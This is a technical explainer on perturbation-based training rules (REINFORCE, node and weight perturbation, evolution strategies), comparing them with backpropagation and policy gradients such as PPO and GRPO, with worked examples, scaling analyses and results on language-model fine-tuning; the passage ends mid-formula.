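### Williams's rule

Node perturbation adds noise to a network that would otherwise be deterministic. Some networks are random by design, because their units or outputs are draws from a probability distribution. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general rule for training them from a reward r:

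Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ log p(y) / ∂w

Here α is a learning rate, b is a baseline, y is the unit's sampled output, and p(y) is the probability of that output. The last factor, which Williams calls the characteristic eligibility, is the direction that makes the same output more likely. The rule moves the weights in that direction if the reward was above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it was below. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility".

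Williams's standard example is a unit that either fires (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). Its probability of firing, p, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its summed input increases. If p follows the usual logistic curve, a weight's eligibility is (y − p) times the input it multiplies.

Suppose such a unit has the same inputs as before, 3 and 1, and weights of zero, so that it fires half the time. Firing earns a reward of 2 and silence earns 1:

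| What the unit does | Update with no baseline | Update with a baseline of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, reward 2 | α × (3, 1) | α × (0.75, 0.25) |
| Stays silent, reward 1 | α × (−1.5, −0.5) | α × (0.75, 0.25) |
| Average | α × (0.75, 0.25) | α × (0.75, 0.25) |

In both columns, the average update is α times the gradient of the expected reward. Williams proved this for any REINFORCE rule that uses one learning rate for all the weights. The proof resembles the derivation of ES, but uses the probabilities of outputs instead of those of noisy weights. The baseline doesn't affect the average update because the probabilities always sum to 1, so making one output more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount.

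But the baseline can affect where training ends. Without one, any positive reward makes the unit more likely to repeat its last output, even if the other output would have earned more. If the unit happens not to fire on a few early trials, its probability of firing drops, leaving fewer chances for the larger reward from firing to raise it again. Williams notes that such a unit can settle permanently on the inferior output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely. Two rules can therefore follow the same gradient on average and still end in different places. Williams also had no general proof that REINFORCE converges, and reported that it was typically very slow even when it succeeded.

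### One rule, three places for noise

REINFORCE requires only a random quantity whose probability depends smoothly on the weights. If each unit's summed input is drawn from a bell curve centred on its usual value, the eligibility of the sum is the noise divided by σ². By the chain rule, each weight's eligibility is that value multiplied by the weight's input, which gives node perturbation with the sign flipped for a reward. If the weights themselves are drawn from a bell curve around θ, the eligibility of each weight is its own noise divided by σ², and REINFORCE becomes ES. Salimans and colleagues describe their estimator as similar to REINFORCE for this reason.

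In *Gradient learning in spiking neural networks by dynamic perturbation of conductances*, Fiete and Seung compare two derivations of node perturbation. The REINFORCE proof allows large noise, but it needs a smooth probability distribution and gives node perturbation only if the noise is Gaussian. Their own proof allows other kinds of noise, as long as the noise is small and roughly independent from moment to moment.

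When the noise isn't tiny, where it is added also determines what each rule optimizes. ES increases the average score of networks with disturbed weights, while REINFORCE with random actions increases the average score of one network whose actions vary. Suppose an agent has learned to walk along the edge of a cliff. It will score badly under ES if it can do so only with precisely set weights. However robust its weights are, it will also score badly under REINFORCE with random actions if a single random step sideways is fatal.

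### Random actions and exact derivatives

Williams also considered networks in which only the output units are random. Trial and error then takes place only over outputs, and the rest of the network is deterministic, so the trainer can compute the eligibility of every weight by backpropagation. This requires derivatives of the network but not of the reward, which may come from a game, a person or a program that checks answers.

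Policy-gradient methods, which include most of the reinforcement learning used on language models, work this way. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picks the second. The derivative of that token's log-probability with respect to the three scores is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). The trainer multiplies this by the reward minus the baseline and sends the result backwards through the network. Apart from that multiplier, the calculation is the same as in ordinary training on text, with the sampled token treated as the right answer.

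PPO and GRPO are methods of this type. PPO limits how much one update can change the probabilities of actions, and normally trains a second network to predict the reward, which it uses as the baseline. GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the baseline is 0.25. Before GRPO rescales the multipliers, every token in the right answer gets 0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25. The model explores by writing different answers with the same weights, whereas ES compares copies with different weights.

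A policy gradient uses trial and error to find out which answers score well, and exact derivatives to work out which weights produced them. Perturbation and gradient descent are two ends of a scale with several intermediate points. Supervised training by backpropagation involves no trial and error over the network's outputs. Policy gradients add noise to the outputs, node perturbation adds it to every unit and keeps only a single local derivative, and evolution strategies (ES) add it to every weight and need no derivatives.

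A trainer can also make every hidden unit random and train each one by REINFORCE. Every unit receives the same overall reward, so the rule has to estimate each unit's effect on that reward while all the others are varying too. Williams observes that such a rule makes no use of what the trainer knows about how the units are connected. *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning* reports that this approach learned suboptimal solutions, even with various methods for reducing the noise in the updates. A trainer can sometimes avoid trial and error even when the hidden units are random. Williams showed that if a unit's output can be written as its mean plus a random number times a scale, backpropagation can pass through the unit by treating the random number as another input.

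Noise can also be used to learn the backward connections. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, added noise to hidden activity and recorded how each output changed. They averaged the correlations over many trials and stored them in a separate set of feedback weights, which then carried the output error back to the hidden units, much as backpropagation would. Because these weights capture how the hidden units affect the outputs, they remain useful for later examples as long as the network changes slowly.

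They also found that the direction of the noise matters. For small noise, the average learning signal is the true gradient multiplied by the noise's covariance, a measure of how strongly the noise varies in each direction. The signal therefore loses any part of the gradient that lies in directions without noise. Kang and colleagues confined the noise to the few directions in which activity normally varies, which improved learning because most of the useful gradient lay there. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method clearly beat noise in all directions but fell short of backpropagation.

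### When the reward comes late

In many tasks the reward arrives only after a long series of steps. Learning from a delayed reward is harder in a recurrent network, where units feed back into one another, because one small disturbance can affect everything that follows. Backpropagation through time treats each time step as another layer of one very deep network. It stores the activity at every step, then computes gradients backwards from the last one.

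Node perturbation only needs to store a running total for each weight, called an eligibility trace. At every step, the trainer adds the unit's current noise times the current input through that weight. When the trial ends, the trainer changes the weight in proportion to the trace times the difference between the reward and its baseline. Suppose the two-weight unit has inputs (3, 1) and noise 0.01 at one step, then inputs (0, 1) and noise −0.02 at the next. The traces are 0.03 for a and 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 for b. If the reward is above its baseline, a rises and b falls.

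Williams had already described an episodic form of REINFORCE that keeps one such running total per weight, and noted that it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past times. A trial may have succeeded because of what happened in its first tenth of a second, but the update also includes the noise from every other moment. Fiete and Seung extended the idea to networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. They proposed that special synapses in the brain might supply the noise while another brain area broadcasts the reward. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) also derives node perturbation for recurrent networks from REINFORCE, and shows that the average update follows the true gradient.

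*Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) uses "eligibility trace" in a different sense, for running totals of derivatives that leave out how a change at one moment affects later activity through the recurrent connections. These traces lose part of the gradient. The traces in node perturbation avoid this loss because the final reward reflects all the effects of the noise, including those that pass through the recurrent connections.

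The noise has to change during the trial. If a unit received the same noise at every step, the trainer would learn only whether the unit's sum should be higher or lower overall. A trial of 1,000 steps therefore involves 1,000 random numbers per unit. Weight perturbation needs only one random number per weight, which can stay fixed for the whole trial.

When a score is available at every step, the trainer can also assign credit immediately. *Gradient-free training of recurrent neural networks using random perturbations* (García Fernández, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) multiplied each step's noise by the change in loss at that same step, for both node and weight perturbation. This keeps unrelated errors at other steps from affecting how that noise is credited. However, if the noise at one step causes an error ten steps later, the update doesn't account for that effect.

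| Rule | Where noise enters | What gets the credit | Derivatives needed | When credit is assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with a known loss | Nowhere | Each weight, by exact calculation | Loss and whole network | At each step, or back through the whole sequence |
| Policy gradients, such as PPO and GRPO | Actions or tokens | Each sampled action, then the weights behind it | Network, but not the reward | Per action from later rewards, or one score per episode |
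| REINFORCE in every unit | Each unit's output | The output the unit happened to produce | Each unit's own log-probability | Usually per episode, through a trace |
| Node perturbation | Each unit's summed input | The unit's noise times its input | Only that of the sum, which is the input | Usually per episode; per step in García Fernández and colleagues |
| Weight perturbation and ES | Each weight | The weight's own noise | None | Usually per episode; per step in García Fernández and colleagues |

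### Cognitive tasks learned from one reward per trial

*Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* (Miconi, 2017) tested whether a rule of this kind could train recurrent networks on tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. Most of the networks had 200 units, each connected to all the others, and their activity kept fluctuating even without input. One arbitrarily chosen unit served as the output. Each unit received a random perturbation about three times a second, and the network received one reward at the end of each trial.

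Plain node perturbation would require every synapse to distinguish the random push from its unit's normal input, and it isn't clear how a real synapse could do this. Miconi instead estimated the push from the unit's own activity by subtracting a short running average. After a push, however, the running average catches up and the difference turns slightly negative for a while, which can cancel the signal. For example, a difference of 0.5 for one step followed by −0.05 for ten steps adds up to zero. Miconi therefore cubed each contribution before adding it to the trace, which changes the total in this example to 0.125 − 0.00125, so the push dominates. In a test without any learning, the resulting updates closely followed those of true node perturbation, but they were essentially random when Miconi left out the cubing.

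In the simplest task, the network received two brief signals separated by a pause and had to output −1 if they were the same and 1 if they were different, so it had to remember the first signal. Across 20 networks, the median number of trials needed to get 95 of 100 consecutive trials right was 843. With longer signals and a pause of one second instead of a fifth of a second, the median was 2,230.

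The second task followed an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots. The network received two noisy signals and a cue for which one mattered, and had to report whether that signal's average was positive or negative. In the third task, a network of 400 units controlled 16 muscles of a simulated arm and had to reach for one of two balls. It learned this in about 3,000 trials. The rule also worked on the first task in a more realistic network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

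Miconi then examined how the trained networks stored information. In the first task, a decoder trained on the activity at one moment could identify the first signal at that moment, but it often did no better than chance later in the trial. A new decoder trained on the later activity could still identify the signal, so the network stored it in a form that changed over time. Near the end of the trial, activity for the four possible pairs of signals merged into two groups, one for "same" and one for "different", and by then the network had largely stopped representing which signals it had received. In the dots task, the activity represented both the relevant and the irrelevant signal, but only the relevant one affected the choice. Researchers had observed similar patterns in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

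These patterns show that recurrent networks can develop quite sophisticated dynamics without backpropagation. But Miconi didn't train the same networks by backpropagation for comparison, so we can't attribute those dynamics to the learning rule. Part of the result may come from the networks' spontaneous activity, which was already rich and changeable before training.

By contrast, Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained networks on some similar tasks with the hybrid form of REINFORCE. At each step, their network assigned probabilities to a few possible actions, such as waiting, choosing left or choosing right, and picked one at random according to those probabilities. Backpropagation through time then assigned credit to the weights. The rule credited each action only with the rewards that followed it,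 since an action can't affect earlier rewards. The hidden units were also noisy, but the rule didn't use this noise to assign credit.

The two studies also handled the baseline differently. Miconi kept a separate running average of the reward for each type of trial, so the trainer had to know each trial's type. Song and colleagues trained a second recurrent network to predict the coming reward from the first network's activity and choices. Learning was much less reliable without this second network, but the first network could perform the task without it after training.

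Song and colleagues' networks also learned to judge the relevant signal in a version of the dots task. Their units responded to mixtures of colour, motion and choice, as the monkeys' neurons had. Both kinds of training can therefore produce networks that ignore an irrelevant signal on cue, with activity that resembles brain recordings in some respects. We can't tell from these studies whether the two sets of networks solved the task by the same mechanism. Song and colleagues used 100 units of a different type, with fewer connections and with gates that control how quickly activity changes, and their networks chose discrete actions while Miconi's produced a graded output. Any difference between the trained networks could come from these design differences instead of the learning rule, and the similarities could come from the demands of the task.

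## What the noise costs as networks grow

Perturbation rules follow the gradient on average, so their main handicap in practice is the number of trials they must average. Each trial yields one number, no matter how many weights or units the trainer perturbed.

Weight perturbation's gradient estimates get noisier as a network gains weights. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from the weights to their best setting, which gives it the shape of a round bowl. The exact gradient points directly away from the bottom, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gets there in one step. Weight perturbation with very small noise on d weights estimates this gradient with a random error about √d times as long as the gradient itself. With a million weights, an update moves about 1,000 units sideways for every unit it moves towards the bottom.

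Sideways movement does little harm if the step is tiny, because the bowl is nearly flat over short distances. A longer step climbs the walls. With a learning rate of η, one step multiplies the loss, on average, by

1 − 2η + (d + 2)η²

The 2η term is progress along the gradient, and the last term is mostly the loss added by moving perpendicular to it. The best learning rate is 1/(d + 2), which removes a fraction 1/(d + 2) of the loss per step. For 1,000 weights, that is about 0.1%. Averaging 30 noise draws before each update raises it to about 2.9%, but each update then takes 30 times as many noisy runs, so the loss falls by about the same amount per run.

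### Two ways to compare learning speed

Werfel and colleagues did the calculation for a linear network with N inputs and M outputs. It learns to copy a "teacher" network of the same shape from random inputs, shown one at a time. They first gave each rule its own best learning rate. The figures below are for 20 inputs and 25 outputs, one of the sizes they simulated:

| Rule | Random numbers per trial | Examples needed to cut the error to about 37% |
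|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None | N = 20 |
| Node perturbation | M = 25 | MN = 500 |
| Weight perturbation | MN = 500 | MN² = 10,000 |

Gradient descent needs about as many examples as the network has inputs, because each random input gives information about only one direction in input space. Node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. Perturbing the weights one at a time doesn't avoid this slowdown. In the journal version of their paper, Werfel and colleagues report that perturbing them all together is faster, but by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the network.

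They then gave all three rules the same, very small learning rate, and the three learning curves became identical. The formula for the bowl explains this, because its last term is negligible when η is far below 1/d, and each step then multiplies the loss by about 1 − 2η under any of the rules. In a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, the curves also matched at a learning rate of 0.0004. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04, neither did node perturbation.

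So the rules reduce the loss in the same basic way. With small enough steps and noise, weight perturbation makes as much progress per update as the exact gradient does at the same learning rate. But backpropagation can take much larger steps, which makes it 500 times faster than weight perturbation in the network above.

This equivalence in loss doesn't necessarily extend to the weights. Individual updates still differ a great deal between the rules, but movement at right angles to the gradient has almost no immediate effect on the loss. Only one setting of the weights copies the teacher in this task, so any rule that succeeds must reach it. We therefore can't infer from this result which solution each rule would reach if there were many.

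### When the task is smaller than the network

Werfel and colleagues describe their setting as a kind of worst case, since every direction in weight space matters equally. In *Weight versus Node Perturbation Learning in Temporally Extended Tasks*, Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2023) found that weight perturbation often does as well as node perturbation, or better, when the task extends over time and has fewer dimensions than the network.

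In their main analysis, a linear network has to turn one fixed input sequence of T steps into a target sequence and receives a single error score at the end. The effective dimension of the task is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. If 100 input neurons carry different mixtures of 50 underlying signals, the effective dimension is 50.

Noise on a combination of weights that the inputs never excite can't affect the error, so only the relevant combinations slow weight perturbation down. Their number is the effective dimension times the number of outputs. A network with 1,000 weights, 10 outputs and an effective dimension of 50 has 500 relevant combinations, and each trial removes about 1/502 of the error. Node perturbation learns at exactly the same speed. It draws fresh noise for each of the 10 outputs at every step, so it explores more than 10 dimensions, and it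 still has to learn all 500 relevant combinations.

Node perturbation leaves more error at the end of training when trials are longer. In a long trial, most of its noise changes the outputs in ways that no setting of the weights could reproduce, which affects the score without providing useful information. Weight perturbation keeps its noise fixed for the whole trial, and any change in the output comes from a weight change that the trainer could make. When Züge and colleagues compared the rules using noise that disturbed the outputs equally, the remaining error was proportional to the trial length for node perturbation and to the effective dimension for weight perturbation. In a trial of 200 steps with an effective dimension of 50, node perturbation would end with about four times as much error as weight perturbation. Noise that varies more slowly narrows this gap if the inputs also vary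 slowly.

Weight perturbation does worse when each trial covers only part of the task. Its updates also disturb weights that the other parts need, so it has to take smaller steps. If a task has ten equal parts and each trial shows one, weight perturbation learns roughly ten times more slowly than node perturbation. In Werfel's task, each trial shows a single random input, which amounts to one part in N and accounts for the extra factor of N. Larger batches help weight perturbation because each trial then covers more of the task.

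García Fernández and colleagues found a different ranking in recurrent networks. On three benchmarks, including weather prediction, a version of node perturbation based on changes in activity performed about as well as backpropagation through time and far better than weight perturbation. But they redrew the weight noise at every time step, so weight perturbation lost the advantage of keeping its noise fixed.

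### Deeper networks

Depth also makes training less stable. In *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues (2022) analysed deep linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that node perturbation needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, depending on depth and width, and that the weights often grew out of control.

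The instability appears when the network can't match its target exactly. Some error then remains on every example, so the random part of the updates never shrinks to zero and the weights keep wandering. In a deep network, larger weights in one layer enlarge the gradients in the layers before it. The noise in an update grows with those gradients, so the wandering can speed up. Normalizing the weights counteracts this.

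Dalm and colleagues reduced the noise by decorrelating the inputs to every layer. When two inputs usually rise and fall together, it is harder to work out which of them affected the loss, and the correlation also adds to the noise in node perturbation. They trained an extra matrix for each layer that transforms its inputs so that they no longer vary together. They also tested a more accurate, layer-by-layer version of node perturbation, which adds noise to one layer at a time and needs a separate run for each. These are the best test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

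| Method | No hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Node perturbation | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| Node perturbation, decorrelated | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Layer-by-layer node perturbation, decorrelated | Same rule as above | 46.3% |
| Backpropagation | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| Backpropagation, decorrelated | 40.9% | 54.3% |

Adding layers made plain node perturbation worse but improved the decorrelated version. Decorrelation also helps backpropagation, so the fairest comparison is between the two methods with decorrelation, where node perturbation scored 46.3% and backpropagation 54.3%. On the training images the gap was much wider, at 52.6% against 99.6%.

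On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the layer-by-layer rule reached only 2.0% accuracy with one noise sample per update. With 100 samples it reached 13.4%, close to the 14.5% from backpropagation. The network had six layers, so each 100-sample update took about 600 noisy runs. Deep networks can still learn by perturbation, but accurate updates take a great deal of computation.

Recent results for weight perturbation are similar. On handwritten digits, Züge and colleagues reported 92.3% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for gradient descent on batches, after 50,000 updates in a network with one hidden layer. Inoue reported 97% in October 2026, from experiments for a 2023 thesis that used 450,000 updates and 10,000 images per batch. Weight perturbation can therefore close most of the earlier gap, but doing so took the equivalent of 75,000 passes through the training images. After ten passes,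 weight perturbation had reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%.

With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1% accuracy in ten passes. In longer runs, training collapsed with batches of 4,000 but reached about 93% with batches of 10,000. Smaller learning rates or averaging over several draws made the deep networks more stable.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

ES can fine-tune language models with billions of weights using a population of 30 noisy copies, which is surprising given these results. Earlier work used thousands of copies for far smaller networks. According to the bowl formula, 30 copies should make almost no progress in billions of dimensions.

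But the formula assumes that the bowl is equally steep in every direction. Suppose a bowl with a million weights is curved in only ten directions and flat in the rest. The best step from a single draw then removes 1/12 of the loss, just as in a bowl with ten weights. The update still moves a long way in the flat directions, but this doesn't change the loss. The sum of the curvature over all directions limits the step, and this sum need not grow with the number of weights.

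Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that a few steep directions account for most of the possible improvement from fine-tuning, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the model. To test this, they made 240 noisy copies of each of four models with between half a billion and 7 billion weights, and scored the copies on school mathematics, science questions and a test of common sense. They then calculated how much the best of N copies would improve on the original. The gains levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies for every size of model, and larger models did not consistently need more, provided the noise was small enough.

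The levelling-off is weak evidence by itself, since the best of a growing sample usually improves more and more slowly. The absence of a trend with model size is stronger evidence. However, Liang and colleagues didn't measure the curvature directly, and ES doesn't work by picking the best copy.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used ES to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per update. At the start, a fair share of the copies beat the model they came from. Later in training, usually every copy was worse than the model, yet the model kept improving. This is possible because ES depends on the differences between the copies' scores. Near the top of a hill, every long stride leads downhill, but strides toward the summit lose less height. Directions that scored relatively well with large noise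 also tended to do so with small noise.

With smaller noise, some copies beat the original, but the model learned more slowly. The reward had many tiny bumps, which hid the differences between nearby copies.

Their model splits each update into progress along the gradient and random movement at right angles to it. A larger population leaves the progress unchanged and shrinks the random part in proportion to the square root of the population size. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. It reduces the improvement from each update by an amount proportional to the total curvature divided by the population size. Once this reduction is small, further copies add little, and in the Sudoku runs the improvement per update levelled off at around 30 copies. Thirty copies are far too few to measure the gradient accurately, but they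 are enough for training because the network tolerates the errors.

Fewer than 30 copies may be enough. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) used two copies to improve models that were already fairly capable at mathematics and question classification. Training with two copies failed when they normalized the scores. Normalizing two unequal scores always turns them into 1 and −1, so a trivial difference produces as large an update as an important one.

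The flat directions aren't perfectly flat, however. Liang and colleagues found that with fixed training settings, the reward often rose, peaked and then fell. In their account, the reward improves quickly along the steep directions, while random movement along the others builds up until it lowers the reward. GRPO runs showed a similar pattern, so the problem isn't unique to ES.

### Training from scratch

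The explanation for small populations depends on the model being pretrained. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that adjusting a few parameters can work as well as adjusting all of a pretrained model's weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite an extreme example in which a model learned a mathematical reasoning task through changes to only 13 parameters. Gan and Isola suggest that pretraining leaves the model in a broad region of good solutions, where a few directions matter for each new task.

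A randomly initialized network lacks this head start, because training must build the features that fine-tuning only adjusts. Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with ES, but they say only very large populations made this feasible. An easy task may need a far smaller population. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies to train a digit classifier with 60,000 weights from a random start.

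*Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with standard reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots. In the game Breakout, ES levelled off at an average reward of about 1.5 when it learned from the screen. DQN, which uses backpropagation to learn how much reward each action will bring, reached about 30. ES reached about 4 when it received the game's memory state instead of the image. On a simulated running robot, ES needed about 20 times as long as PPO.

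ES was better in some respects. Its results were more consistent from run to run, and it learned some robot tasks on which PPO failed to converge. Starting DQN from ES-trained weights sped up learning in the simple game Flappy Bird but brought little or no benefit in the harder environments.

These experiments were fairly small, so the Breakout result shows only how much two rules can differ in performance when compute is modest. ES might still learn the game with more compute, since Salimans and colleagues had shown that it can compete on many Atari games with hundreds of processors.

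### What a fixed budget can rule out

Such a gap could affect whether a network learns to plan, as well as its score. Suppose a network can get most of its reward from simple rules of thumb and a little more by planning. In the bowl, 1,000 steep directions can stand for the rules of thumb, and one direction a hundredth as steep can stand for planning. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum along the steep directions in one step. Each step also removes 1% of the remaining distance along the shallow direction, so after 10,000 steps it has learned both the rules of thumb and planning.

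Weight perturbation needs a learning rate of about 0.001 because noise from all the steep directions limits its step size. After 10,000 steps it has mostly learned the rules of thumb but has covered, on average, only about 10% of the distance in the planning direction. A trainer who stopped then would have a network that plays reasonably well and doesn't plan. With enough further training, the same rule would also learn to plan.

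Assuming a smooth, bowl-shaped loss probably makes the perturbation rule look better than it is, because every small step towards planning then lowers the loss. If partly developed planning brings no benefit, as Hubinger and colleagues suspect is true of search in general, the loss may be flat for much of the way. Gradient descent would struggle there too, but it could detect a much weaker slope than the perturbation rule could.

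This argument is speculative. None of the experiments above looked for planning inside the networks, and a low score in Breakout could equally reflect poor vision or clumsy control. But the argument shows why a comparison of training rules has to match the networks on score as well as computation.

Fine-tuning is different because the most compute-intensive training is already done. If pretraining by backpropagation has produced a model that can plan, ES only has to change when the model plans or what it plans for, and a few dozen noisy copies may be enough for that.

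## Which weights each rule settles on

Two training rules can reach the same score with different weights. Adding noise to the weights, as evolution strategies (ES) do, can cause this in two ways. The noise changes what the rule optimizes, so the rule favours weights whose neighbours also score well. The noise also pushes the weights along null directions, where movement doesn't change the score, so optimizing the score doesn't push them back.

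### How noise favours flat regions

ES optimizes the smoothed objective, which is the average score over a cloud of noisy copies. When the noise is small, we can work out how this differs from the ordinary objective. The loss of a noisy copy is roughly the loss at the centre of the cloud, plus a slope term proportional to the noise, plus a curvature term proportional to the noise squared. The slope term averages to zero because the noise is positive as often as negative. The curvature term does not, which gives:

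L_σ(θ) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) × Tr H(θ)

Here L is the ordinary loss at weights θ, L_σ is the smoothed loss, and H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Each diagonal entry is the curvature along one weight, and the trace, Tr H, is their sum. The other entries don't contribute because the noise is independent across weights. ES therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on total curvature, with a strength that grows with the square of the noise scale.

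For the two-weight unit, the trace is 18 + 2 = 20 whatever the weights are, which is why its smoothed loss contains the constant 10σ². All of the unit's perfect solutions are equally flat, so smoothing does not favor any of them.

Smoothing matters when solutions differ in sharpness. Suppose the score depends on one weight and has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. One has a height of 10 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.1, and the other has a height of 6 and a width of 1. Averaging a peak of height h and width w over the noise lowers its top to h × w / √(w² + σ²):

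| Noise scale σ | Top of the narrow peak | Top of the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 9.81 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.07 | 5.97 |
| 0.2 | 4.47 | 5.88 |

The broad peak overtakes the narrow one when σ reaches about 0.135. The curvature formula gives about 0.09 because it becomes inaccurate once the noise is nearly as wide as the peak. With more weights, much less noise is enough, since each additional weight reduces a peak's height by the same factor. If the peaks had these widths along each of 100 weights, noise of 0.02 would lower the narrow one to 1.4 and the broad one only to 5.9.

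ES can still miss the broad peak because it moves by local steps. With one weight and σ at 0.2, the narrow peak remains a local maximum on the smoothed surface, so a run that starts beside it will probably stay there.

### Flatter weights may or may not behave differently

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the preference with a loss whose smallest version is (yz − 1)²/2, where y and z are two weights in series that have to multiply to 1. At any solution the trace is y² + z², which is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and about 16 for the pair (4, 0.25). With noise of 0.1, the average loss is about 0.01 around the first pair and 0.08 around the second.

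Gradient descent with very small steps never changes y² − z², so if the weights start unbalanced, they stay that way. Zhang and colleagues prove that under weight perturbation, again with very small steps, this difference shrinks on average at a rate of 2σ². With σ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, it halves about every 3,500 steps, and the weights approach the balanced pair. The effect disappears as σ goes to zero.

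But both pairs multiply an input by 1, so they compute the same function. Here the preference for flatness changes the weights without changing the network's behaviour.

The two-weight unit gives a different result when each weight is replaced with two weights in series, so that a = pq and b = rt, and all four start at 0.01. The output is still 3a + b and the target is still 1. Under gradient descent with small steps, a grows much faster than b because its input is three times as large, and training ends near a = 0.33, b = 0.

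Smoothing adds σ² × (9p² + 9q² + r² + t²) to the loss, plus a constant. When p = q and r = t, this penalty is 6σ² at a = 1/3, b = 0 but only 2σ² at a = 0, b = 1. Noise in the path with the larger input disturbs the output more, so the smoothed loss is lower when the output comes through the other path. With σ at 0.1, following the gradient of the smoothed loss slowly moves the weights to about a = 0, b = 0.99.

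Both solutions fit the training input almost perfectly. On a new input of (1, 1), the gradient descent solution outputs 0.33 and the smoothing solution outputs 0.99. A preference for flat regions can therefore change how a network generalizes, but we can't infer that it does from flatness alone.

### Evidence that ES finds flatter weights

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, gave the first demonstration, on landscapes with only two parameters. They compared ES with finite differences, which estimate the slope at a single point:

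- **A narrowing path:** The score rises along a path that gets narrower. Finite differences followed the path to the end, but ES with noise of 0.12 stopped early, because further along too much of its cloud fell off the path.
- **A series of small peaks:** Finite differences got stuck on the first peak. ES with noise of 0.16 passed over all of them and reached the best region.
- **A donut:** The score is high in a ring around a hole where it is zero. ES with noise of 0.16 settled in the middle of the hole, where the average score of its cloud was highest even though the centre itself scored nothing.

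In all three cases, ES behaved more like finite differences as the noise shrank.

They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They compared ES with a genetic algorithm and with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. They took ten networks from each method, all scoring around 6,000. They made 1,000 copies of each network with noise of 0.02, and divided the median score of the copies by the score of the original. The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others.

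ES had trained with exactly this amount of noise, so unsurprisingly its networks were the most robust. The result still shows that networks with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they perform after small changes to their weights. It doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because TRPO differs from ES in several other ways, including how it explores and how much simulation it used. TRPO's networks were also more robust than those from the genetic algorithm, which does add noise to weights, so noise during training can't be the only influence on robustness. Lehman and colleagues left open whether networks that are robust to weight noise are also robust to anything else, such as changes in the environment.

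Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, found a similar difference between ES and PPO. They measured how much noise it took to make half of a network's noisy copies fail the task. ES networks tolerated more noise than PPO networks in every setting they tested. But on a simulated running robot, which seems to need finely tuned weights, ES scored lower than the gradient-based methods.

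Zhang and colleagues proved that weight perturbation with mirrored pairs gets close to a flat minimum if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth enough. They define a flat minimum as a solution with the smallest trace among those with the lowest loss. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of weights. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

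Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also show that a flat solution is not a reliable sign that a network learned by perturbation. On two classification tasks with convex losses and 10,000 weights, both methods reached similar training loss and test accuracy, but weight perturbation found flatter solutions. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million weights, using the whole training set at every step so that random batches couldn't influence the result. Both methods reduced the estimated trace, and in most cases gradient descent ended with the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because gradient descent used a large learning rate, and large steps can't settle in a sharp valley.

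### Drift along null directions

Noise can also lead the two rules to different solutions that are equally flat. The ES update is a weighted sum of random noise, and the part along a null direction (one that doesn't change the loss) rarely cancels completely, so ES moves along that direction while gradient descent doesn't.

How far it moves is easy to calculate. Take a weight that has no effect on the score. In the version of ES that Qiu and colleagues used on language models, the update to this weight is

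(α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

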